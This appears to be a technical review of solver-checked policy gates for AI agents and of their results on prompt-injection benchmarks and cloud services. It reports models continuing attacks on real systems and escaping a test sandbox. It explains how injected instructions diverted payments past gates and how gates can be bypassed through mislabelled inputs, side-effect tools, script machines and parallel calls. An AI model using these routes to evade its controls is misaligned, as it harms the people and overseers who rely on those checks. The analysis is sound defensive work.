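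The Soteria experiments covered four models and 207 tasks: the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, committed 11 violations on the 50 airline tasks when it had only the written policy. With Soteria, no model committed a violation on any benchmark, and Opus's share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88%.

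The count of zero violations is limited evidence that Soteria works, because its run-time monitor blocks any call that would break one of the formal rules, and He and colleagues count violations of those same rules. A working monitor should score at or near zero however badly the rules match the airline's policy. He and colleagues wrote the rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand, then corrected some mistranslated rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, since the benchmark scores those independently.

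Some Toolathlon tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce this by refusing actions, but Dafny can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use a solver to check every tool call before it runs. According to *NOMOS*, people guide a language model in translating the policy into SMT-LIB, and the solver checks each call against the resulting constraints. The solver enforces the policy at run time, one call at a time, and doesn't search for contradictions that would affect other calls. A lower violation rate with this check in place therefore wouldn't show that the rules are consistent.

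### Injected instructions

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use Z3 before deployment, while a language model is still writing the policy. The model proposes rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds. Z3 then tests the proposed rules against a list of security assertions with this query:

∃r ∃v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

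Here r is a record of a tool call and its circumstances, and v is the policy's verdict. The query is the invariant check from earlier with the verdict written out as a variable. For example, to check the assertion that the agent never sends anything to an address taken from untrusted content, Z3 searches for a record in which the action sends data out, the address is untrusted and the verdict is "allow". If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules. The policy goes into use only when every such query is unsatisfiable.

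The search can cover every case because each field of the record has a short list of possible values. For an email address, for instance, the record stores where the address came from rather than the address itself, and the six options include "the user named it", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Ordinary code fills in most fields, such as whether the task's permissions include the tool. A language model fills in a few others, including the origin of each argument, its role in the task, and whether a calendar entry is related to the user's request.

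Z3 doesn't check whether the model records the right values. If a cleverly written email leads the model to record the attacker's address as one that the user named, the verified policy can allow the call, and the assertion still holds for every record. An unsatisfiable result rules out violations of the listed assertions, provided that the records are right, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in claiming that it guarantees the absence of "exploitable loopholes".

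For the main experiment, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues developed the policies on half of the task-and-attack pairs in AgentDojo and half of those in AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, then tested them on the remaining pairs. With each of four models as the agent, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defence. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1%.

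The agents already resisted most of these attacks by themselves, so the policy had little room to improve on them. Gemma-4-26B gives a harder test. Without a gate, it carried out 46.5% of the attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks in the *NOMOS* experiments. AgentDojo comes with no written policy, so Corners wrote a one-page policy of its own, which compiled into three rules:

- The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
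- It may not set a password that came from anyone but the user.
- It may not change anything unless the user asked for a change.

With these rules in place, none of the 288 attacks reached its goal. In 122 of them, the agent tried to send the attacker money or set the attacker's password, but the gate refused every attempt, so the result doesn't depend on the agent ignoring the attacks.

In 8 of the 288 cases, the injection still caused a payment. One attack asks for a transfer that includes the bank details of someone the user recently had pizza with. In most of these cases, the agent paid that person. The gate allowed the payment because the recipient was in the transaction history. AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure because the attacker received nothing. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases, and the payments totalled $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of this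 in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

Z3 could prove that every payment under this policy goes to a named or known payee, and the proof would hold for all 19 of these cases. The third rule was supposed to stop these payments, but the gate treats any payment to a known payee as one the user requested. Corners suggests a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but hasn't tested it.

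Progent, a system that decides which tools and arguments the agent may use for each task, also uses an SMT solver. Its latest version uses the solver to check whether a policy update narrows or widens the set of permitted calls. This is the comparison of two policy versions described earlier, run while the agent works. It is useful because only an update that widens the set could give an injected instruction new power.

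Progent reports that hand-written policies cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to zero, and that policies written by a language model for each request cut it to 1.0%. When Corners ran the automatic version on the banking tasks with gemma-4-26B, 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks were in two bill-paying tasks where the user's request didn't name the account to pay, so a policy derived from the request couldn't restrict the recipient. Corners was testing a competitor, but it used the same tasks, attacks and model for both systems. Both sets of figures compare Progent with an undefended agent, so they don't isolate the effect of its solver.

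In VeriGuard, a language model writes each policy as Python code, along with a contract that specifies what the code must do. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract and returns a counterexample if it doesn't, and the model revises the code until the proof succeeds. This finds errors in the code but not in the contract, and a language model still has to translate the agent's data into the code's inputs at run time. *NOMOS* reports that VeriGuard was tested on three benchmarks other than τ²-bench and AgentDojo and that its code has not been released, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other systems.

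### Checked against unchecked

The Slack tasks in *NOMOS* come closest to a live test of a policy check. One compiled rule blocked actions directed at a recipient the user hadn't named. It identified the recipient from an argument called `recipient`, but the tools for posting to a channel and for inviting people have no such argument. This version of the gate treats a condition with a missing argument as false, so the rule could never block a call to those tools.

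Corners ran the agent behind these rules and then behind a repaired set. A check had found that the rule's argument didn't match the tools' arguments and had substituted a broader condition that covers any target, including channels and users. The sets were otherwise identical. With the repaired set, the number of attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

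This is good evidence that a dead rule can matter in practice. The program that found it only compared names. A solver would also have found it, using the query for rules that can never apply, if the formal model had included each tool's arguments. The heavy loss of ordinary work came from the repair. A narrower replacement might have reduced that loss, but a solver can't determine what the rule should have been.

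For the travel and office tasks, Corners recompiled the policy for the version with the check, so the comparison mixes the effect of the check with chance differences between compilations. On the office tasks, for example, the share of attacks that ran fell from 7.3% to zero, but the two rule sets also differed in another rule.

Zhang and colleagues report no experiment with rules that Z3 had not checked, but their other results show that passing the check doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete ordinary tasks. They repeated the automatic part of the process on AgentDyn, with three different models writing the rules and nobody reviewing them. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against any of the three policies, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%. All three policies should have passed the same check, because the method releases a policy only after Z3 has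 found no counterexample. The assertions describe what the agent must never do, so a policy that refuses nearly everything satisfies them easily.

He and colleagues did switch their verifier on and off, but it checks plans, and the policy stayed the same throughout. They added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
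|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the run-time monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed three violations for each model, which could be chance because each task was run only once. The monitor removed the rest. A model can depart from its plan while carrying it out, so verifying the plan had little effect without enforcing the rules on each call. This result doesn't settle whether checking the policy itself is useful, because a monitor, unlike a language model, follows its rules exactly, including faulty ones.

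### Legitimate work refused

The price of a gate varies enormously between settings. These are the results from *NOMOS* for gemma-4-26B on all four parts of AgentDojo:

| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
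| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The agent does worst on Slack, where it fails six tasks out of seven. Few companies would accept a messaging assistant that fails this often, however safe it is. It fails because ordinary Slack tasks often require acting on something the agent has just read, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted and sending the summary to the team. The user names neither the article's address nor the channel, and a rule that admits only targets the user has named cannot distinguish the colleague's link from an attacker's.

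In banking, the loss of 8.3 points is four runs out of 48, which is not statistically significant in Corners' test. The gate refused only three payments in those 48 runs. In two of them, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. The third was a refund that the agent had misdirected to the user's own account. The rest of the loss came from runs in which the gate refused nothing, so part of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

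Zhang and colleagues' policies similarly reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed, from 87.8% to 75.5% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and from 65.3% to 61.2% with GPT-4o mini. Soteria raised completion on most of the airline and retail tests, but on Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of the tasks with it and 30.2% without. However, many of the completions without Soteria broke a rule. Counting only completions that broke no rules, the rates were 18.6% with Soteria and 11.6% without. Soteria also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies.

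Corners had a language model judge 109 calls, from successful τ²-bench runs without a gate, that its rules would have refused. The judge considered 57 of them permitted. In 48 of those 57, the customer had approved several changes at once, but the gate required a separate "yes" for each. An agent can recover from such a refusal by asking again, but it doesn't always. In one live run, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the agent's data format, and the agent tried again. The gate refused the second attempt because it had already used up the customer's "yes" on the first. The agent blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human.

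It can be hard to tell whether a refusal was a mistake. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested another gate on the airline tasks, with 16 rules that a language model compiled. In one task, the benchmark's solution upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes its flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate refused the call, although the same call appears in the solution. The refusal was correct because the policy prohibits changing flights on a basic economy booking. Counting every refused call that matches the solution as an error would have misclassified this refusal.

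### Fixed tools and simulated users

Benchmarks keep the tools and tasks fixed, which makes experiments repeatable, but they don't show how much work it takes to keep a policy up to date. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a policy developed for one benchmark is used on another. The agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks with the policy developed for AgentDyn, but 10% with the one developed for AgentDojo. On AgentDojo's tasks, completion fell from 75.5% with its own policy to 22.4% with AgentDyn's. No attacks succeeded with either swapped policy, because each refused so much. A company that adds a new tool to its agent every month would probably face a milder version of this problem each time.

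Developers can also unintentionally fit a defence to the benchmark. Corners wrote its own AgentDojo policies, and revised the banking policy after seeing that it made ordinary tasks fail. It made the revision without looking at the attacks, but its banking results still don't show how the policy performs on unseen tasks. This is less of a concern for the strong results on τ²-bench, because the benchmark's developers wrote those policies.

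A language model playing a customer will readily confirm five changes one by one, but a real customer might hang up or start saying "yes" without reading. In the second case, the gate would record a valid confirmation even though the customer hadn't checked the change.

AgentDojo's attackers are also limited to inserting text into existing records, whereas a real attacker could add a record to the victim's transaction history by sending them a small payment. A gate that treats everyone in the history as a known payee, as Corners' banking rule does, would then allow payments to the attacker. No AgentDojo score reflects this risk, and neither would a proof about the rule.

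AgentDojo can undercount or overcount successful attacks. It counted the diverted bank payments as failed attacks. With Llama as the agent, it counted 11 Slack attacks as successful even though the gate had blocked every malicious call, because for that goal it scores the calls the agent attempts, whether or not they run.

In all these experiments, the researchers routed the agent's tool calls through the gate. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that no action can have an outside effect without first passing their check. A company using such a gate would have to ensure this in its own systems.

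## What cloud providers report from policy checking in use

Most of the experiments with live agents used a handful of rules and a few hundred simulated tasks. Cloud providers have been checking policies on a far larger scale for years, though most of those policies govern people and ordinary programs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the longest published record.

### Zelkova

AWS customers write access policies that determine, for example, who may read a stored file or send a message to a queue. Zelkova is AWS's tool for comparing such policies. It translates two policies into formulas and checks whether one permits any request that the other refuses, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explained in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018).

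Their example is a storage folder called cs240, which holds a university exam and its answers. Policy X allows students to read the exam, and teaching assistants (TAs) to read both files. Policy Y allows everyone to read anything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. A request has a principal p (whoever is asking), an action and a resource r. The only action here is reading, so we can leave it out:

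X = (p = students ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = TAs ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y = (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = answers)

The language is default-deny, in the sense described earlier. To check that Y permits everything X permits, Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, and there is none. The reverse query, Y ∧ ¬X, is satisfiable:

| Request | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | Allowed | Allowed |
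| A student reads the answers | Refused | Refused |
| A TA reads the answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| A student reads the class roster | Refused | Allowed |
| A stranger reads the answers | Refused | Allowed |

Policy Y denies access only to students, so anyone else can read the answers. In 2018, Zelkova reported which policy was more permissive but did not give users an example of a request that showed the difference. Backes and colleagues planned to add such examples.

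Customers can also write the property they want to check as a policy. Suppose the university wants to allow reading only from its own network. The administrator writes a policy that allows reading from that network and every other action from anywhere. The property holds if the real policy permits nothing beyond this one. Without the second permission, Zelkova would treat any permitted upload as a violation.

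Some of the mistakes Zelkova can catch are hard to see by reading a policy. Suppose a company wants a message queue to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. The operator `ArnEquals` requires every message to specify `mytopic` as its source. `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` requires this only if the message specifies a source, so it also accepts messages that specify none, and anyone in the world can send messages to the queue. Zelkova's built-in check flags the second version and passes the first.

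Access policies rely heavily on text patterns, which are difficult for solvers. The pattern `ab*bc` matches any text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" except "abc", because the pattern needs two separate b's. Zelkova's translation has to exclude this case explicitly. More complicated patterns become regular expressions, and Z3 and CVC4 sometimes never finished on these, so AWS wrote its own extension of Z3 to handle them. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. The extension was the fastest in only 525 of a million satisfiable queries, but at AWS's volume such cases come up often. Taking the first answer saves time but gives up the protection against solver bugs that comparing two answers would provide.

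Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a random sample of one million queries, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds, including translation time. If Zelkova couldn't handle part of a policy, or the solvers timed out, it returned "unknown". These figures are eight years old, and the coverage of AWS's 2026 launches gives no newer ones.

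Several services used Zelkova in 2018. The console for S3, AWS's file storage, used it to label each customer's storage as public or not public. AWS Config, which audits customers' settings, ran a new check whenever someone changed a policy. Another service used Zelkova to check that a customer's policy granted the permissions the service needed, which guards against rules that are too strict. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, AWS still uses automated reasoning, its term for this kind of logical analysis, in IAM Access Analyzer, which determines who can reach a customer's resources.

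The number of queries doesn't measure how many mistakes Zelkova found, because some auditing tools repeat their scans at regular intervals, and checking a sound policy adds as much to the count as checking a faulty one. AWS's internal tool scans the company's own accounts, opens a ticket for each violation and closes it when the owner fixes the policy. The tool probably finds some violations, since AWS would have little reason to run it otherwise, but Backes and colleagues don't say how many tickets it opened.

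### Cedar in AgentCore

AWS now applies this kind of analysis to agents. Its platform for running them, AgentCore, has a gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced Policy, a feature that makes the gateway check every tool call against rules written in Cedar. Policy became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

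Cedar, as described earlier, is default-deny, and its rules either permit or forbid requests. Brooker (2026), who works on AgentCore, gives an example that in simplified form looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == process_refund, resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Brooker writes that no stray prompt or memory can get around this rule, which is true of each refund that passes through the gateway. But the rule doesn't limit the number of refunds, so an agent could still issue ten refunds of $499.

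Cedar leaves out loops and any operation that stores information between requests. Without loops, each rule is a single finite expression that a translator can turn into a formula piece by piece. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* contrasts Cedar with Python, which can express far more but is too difficult to analyse. A general programming language can express conditions that no method can always decide.

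A proof about the formula is useful only if the gateway interprets the rule the same way the formula does, and CSL-Core was weak on this point. Cedar's developers have addressed it more thoroughly than most. They defined the language's meaning in Lean, used Lean to prove that the translation into formulas preserves that meaning, and regularly compare the production code with the Lean definition on many generated inputs. Because this comparison is a test and not a proof, there is still a small chance that the production code differs from the definition on an untested input.

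In AgentCore, a policy goes through several steps:

1. An administrator describes the rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar. Developers can also write Cedar directly.
2. Ordinary code derives the list of valid tools and arguments from the tools' own descriptions, and rejects rules that refer to anything else. This would catch errors like the missing arguments that *NOMOS* found.
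3. Cedar Analysis, the solver-based part, looks for rules that permit everything or nothing, or that contain impossible conditions. The language model uses the results to correct its translation.
4. When someone attaches the policy to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks all the rules together. If it finds a conflict or a redundant rule, the attachment fails with an explanation.

AWS's sample errors are easy to make. One rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum, where the author meant *or*, so it never permits anything. In another sample, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The first rule has no effect because the second forbids every refund it permits.

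Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only when the order also exceeds 200 units. Limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units now get the discount, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

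These checks don't verify that the gateway receives correct facts. AWS points out that a customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the language model can't alter, but that the order quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. AWS argues that this is safe because the gateway rejects any value the policy doesn't allow. However, if the model leaves "limited edition" off the list of product types, the exception doesn't apply and the gateway permits the discount. Another AWS rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it also takes the date from the tool call. The gateway applies these rules to what the model reports, so they restrict what the agent can do only if the tool checks those values against the company's records.

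AWS has since added inputs that are even harder to verify. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026), these policies can now use results from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filters for the text that models read and write. The gateway reliably applies a rule based on a filter's result, even if the filter has missed an attack.

Because of the ban on stored information, plain Cedar rules also can't refer to earlier calls, so AgentCore has added temporal policies that can. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that a call may be safe on its own but harmful after the agent has read untrusted data. These policies are written in Dogwood, the language that Tether's developers criticised for missing long chains of copies.

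### Google's verifier

On 18 August 2026, Google announced its Z3-based verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL). Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can use CEL conditions to decide which workloads to admit. CEL policies may apply to people, programs or agents, and Google is worried that agents now write them.

In the port example described earlier, the verifier negates the author's condition, port > 1024 ∨ port ≤ 80, and uses Z3 to find a port that satisfies the result. All 944 ports from 81 to 1024 satisfy it, and Z3 returned 81. That range also includes port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, so an engineer might have noticed this mistake without a solver. The counterexample doesn't show whether the rule should allow these ports or refuse them.

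Another of Google's examples is a better illustration of how a policy can fit its tests too closely. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent then shortens it:

- *Original*: (production ∧ port = 80) ∨ (production ∧ port = 443)
- *Rewritten*: production ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443

In CEL, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the second line allows port 443 everywhere. Suppose the company's tests try ports 80, 443 and 22 in production and port 80 outside it. The rewritten rule passes all four tests. An agent that edits until the tests pass would stop there, but the verifier compares the two rules on every input and returns port 443 outside production as a case where they differ.

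The remaining example is the unapproved privileged request mentioned earlier. The policy is supposed to refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, but its first line allows privileged production workloads without checking for approval or who made the request.

Google offers these examples as evidence, but its announcement includes no figures on how many teams use the verifier or how many faults it has found in real policies.

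### Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026 and released it as a preview. It combines many of the methods above in one service for agents. Help Net Security describes how it works. Greenlight starts by denying the agent all tools and network destinations, and the team decides which to open. A language model then drafts rules from material the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and looks for paths to resources that the team hasn't approved. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked.

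The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, then enforces the approved rules outside the agent's software. Greenlight later proposes changes based on the agent's recent activity, and people must approve them. The logs are a convenient source of unwritten rules, but they also include anything the agents did that they shouldn't have.

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, illustrates the service with an airline whose agent can cancel, change and book flights. The airline's rule is that the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. According to InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Greenlight translates the rule into mathematics and examines the possible combinations of actions and tools. If one breaks the rule, Greenlight returns it as a counterexample, and if none does, it can produce a proof.

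The airline has to decide when such a rule must hold. If it must hold after every call, the agent has to book the new seat before cancelling the old one, and a solver can check the order of the calls. If it must hold only at the end of the conversation, the agent may cancel first, and the outcome then depends on whether the booking succeeds. If the formal model includes only successful bookings, the solver could prove that the rule holds even though a real passenger could lose the old seat and find the new flight full. The airline also has to define "stranded", including whether it covers a passenger whose new seat is two days later.

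AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, left such conditions out of his keynote. He claimed that agents using Greenlight never break their specified rules, and that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", ITWeb reports. AWS also said in its announcement that companies can trust such agents "with even high-stakes tasks", according to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*.

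Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports Bice's caveat that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety. Greenlight can show that the legal and finance departments' rules contradict each other, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

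Bice's version is the accurate one. Garman's claim about broken rules is defensible if the agent can't bypass the gate and the facts in each call are right. His claim about misinterpretation is not defensible, because a language model drafts the rules from prose and a solver can't check whether they match what the prose means. AWS acknowledges a similar limit in a related product that checks chatbots' answers. The quality of its results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

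Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports another AWS claim, that if a policy holds in one scenario, companies can trust it in all of them and so need to test each rule only once. This reasoning is backwards, because passing a test in one scenario doesn't show that the policy holds in the others. A proof covers all the modelled scenarios together, and it needs repeating whenever someone changes the rules, the tools or the formal model.

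Garman also said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent, but he is right that small error rates compound over many steps. A gate doesn't remove these errors. It can block a step that breaks a rule, which may leave the task unfinished, and it allows a wrong step that breaks no rule, such as booking the wrong one of two permitted flights.

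### No incident rates for agents

The accounts of Zelkova, AgentCore, Google's verifier and Greenlight cited here contain no figures, from the providers or anyone else, on how often deployed agents cause harm with and without the checks. We would need those figures to judge whether these services make agents safer. Greenlight is too new to have a record. Its named customers include Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-auditing technology company LoanLogics, but both only plan to use it. When Amazon announced AgentCore's policies, it quoted the data security company Druva, which was "excited to get started" with them.

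AWS probably has some of the relevant data already. It could publish the share of draft policies that Cedar Analysis rejects, how many calls the gateways block, and how many of those blocked calls were legitimate. Comparing incidents before and after adoption would be harder to interpret, because a company that installs a gateway is likely to reduce its agents' permissions at the same time. The comparison also wouldn't separate the effect of the gateway from that of the solver.

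Most of the evidence therefore has to come from access control, which is an easier problem. In the policies that Zelkova analyses, a request has a few fixed fields, and the service that receives it already has the requester's identity, the file requested and the network the request came from. Backes and colleagues note that the policy language has no arithmetic and that nothing changes while the service handles a request. The service that holds the file also checks the request, so there is normally no other way to reach the data. An agent's tool call, by contrast, may contain values that a language model made up, its effect may depend on earlier calls, and the agent may have another way to do the same thing.

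Access control also has the advantage that many customers want the same properties. "Public" means the same thing for every storage folder, so AWS's specialists could define it once, check the definition carefully and apply it to millions of policies. Business rules differ between companies, as Bice acknowledges, so each company has to write its own and will have far fewer chances to find its mistakes.

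Some requirements may not fit into a formal rule. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS who led much of this work, said in 2025 that mathematics can't express every problem (김, 2025, *실수 안 하는 AI 에이전트, '자동 추론'서 나온다*). If the back-office company lets its agent email customers, for example, a Cedar rule can restrict the recipients and block attachments. But the rule can't stop the agent from promising a refund the company doesn't owe, because no field in the tool call records whether the message is true.

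## Cases in which verified systems and constrained agents failed

The cloud providers' examples are all mistakes that a solver caught. Finding out what a proof misses requires looking for bugs in systems that have already been verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and came with a machine-checked proof that clients get consistent answers.

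### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and the specifications, and they ran the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 in all:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
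|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the solver had crashed |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied a duplicated message a second time, which could overwrite newer data |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, but a sample of 555 bug reports filed in a single year for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a mistake that happens to hide it. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems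 that other techniques had checked at the same cost. He is right that the study can't show whether proof was the best use of the effort, but it is still good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Chapar's developers correctly replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but Chapar's servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs of this kind.

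One of the tool bugs involved Z3, which IronFleet's proofs depended on. The copy of Z3 in IronFleet's download crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. IronFleet's build tool read only the verifier's first message, which counted no errors, and missed the second, which reported the crash. The build tool then accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted `false`. Accepting an agent policy only on an explicit `unsat`, as advised earlier, guards against the same fault. So does regularly giving the tools a case that should fail, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend.

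Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give reliable percentages. The study also left out the operating system and the hardware, which partly explains why the bugs cluster at the edges of the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues cite one earlier study of this kind, in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Yang's team also concluded that verification reduces bugs but doesn't replace testing.

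A checked agent policy similarly depends on unchecked code, which supplies the values its rules use and carries out the calls they permit.

### False and stale values

When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open a file that held its earlier state. If the operating system returned an error, for instance because too many files were open, the server treated the file as missing. It then answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

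The back-office company's gate could make the same mistake with the daily payment total. If the database is unreachable and the code returns 0 instead of an error, a user who has already spent the day's $1,000 can spend another $1,000. A value can also be out of date. Suppose the company demotes an employee from level 4 to level 2 at noon, but the login session still lists level 4 until the evening. The agent can keep deleting records on that employee's behalf all afternoon, because the outdated level satisfies the rule that deletions need level 4.

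The gate should read each value from the company's own records just before it decides, and refuse the call if the reading fails. The policy can also include the age of a value as a variable and require, for example, that the employee's level used for a deletion is at most 60 seconds old. A demoted employee could then still make deletions for up to a minute after the demotion is recorded. But a fresh reading doesn't help if the manager forgot to enter the demotion.

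### Tools that do more than their names suggest

Suppose the company's WRITE tool can set a customer's status to "closed", and a separate job deletes all closed customers every night. An agent working for a level 1 user can then get a record deleted without calling DELETE, even though Z3 can prove that the agent never calls DELETE for users below level 4.

Fonseca and colleagues found a more direct version of this problem in Verdi. The server used line breaks to separate commands, but a client could also put a line break inside an argument, so a single crafted request could run as several commands. A gate in front of such a server would check one command and let the others through.

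One remedy is to write rules about effects instead of tool names, as Tether does for shell commands. A company with simpler needs could run each tool on a copy of its database and compare the contents before and after. If it compares them immediately after the call, it will miss the nightly job. The company also has to repeat the test whenever the tool changes, and an outside vendor may change it without telling anyone.

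### Ways around the gate

Suppose the company gives its agent a tool that runs short scripts for drawing charts. If the machine that runs the scripts can reach the payment provider and holds a payment key, a script can send money without any PAY call. The company can prevent this by giving the key only to the gate and cutting the script machine off from the network. Both measures depend on how the computers are configured, which the formal model usually assumes is correct.

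Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which an assumption about the agents' environment was false. Anthropic had given its Claude models exercises that involved breaking into fictional computer systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left internet access open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. For most of each run, the models believed these systems were part of the exercise.

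Anthropic's account is relevant, although it doesn't involve a formally checked policy, because a formal model can contain the same false assumption. If the model has no action that reaches the outside network, a solver will prove that the agent never reaches it, even if the real cables and settings allow it to.

The agents themselves were not a reliable safeguard. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but another recognised this and carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about the models from so few cases.

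According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner. Such checks find open routes but can't find flaws that nobody knows about. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

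Refusing a call can also lead an agent to try something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The gates in the customer-service experiments described earlier did much better, so the result probably depends on the setup. The survey also notes that the result comes from a single study and needs replication. Still, it suggests that a gap in a gate's coverage matters more than its size implies, because an agent that keeps trying is likely to find it.

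### Two payments at once

The earlier proof about the daily limit assumed that the gate handles one payment at a time. Suppose an agent working for a level 2 user sends two payments of $900 at almost the same moment, and the gate processes them in parallel:

| Step | First payment | Second payment | Recorded total | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, 0 | 0 | 0 |
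| 3 | Passes, since 0 + 900 ≤ 1000 | | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | | Passes for the same reason | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Pays 900, records 0 + 900 | | 900 | 900 |
| 6 | | Pays 900, records 0 + 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

The agent has paid out $1,800, but the recorded total is $900. Anyone watching the recorded total will see nothing wrong, and the gate will allow another $100.

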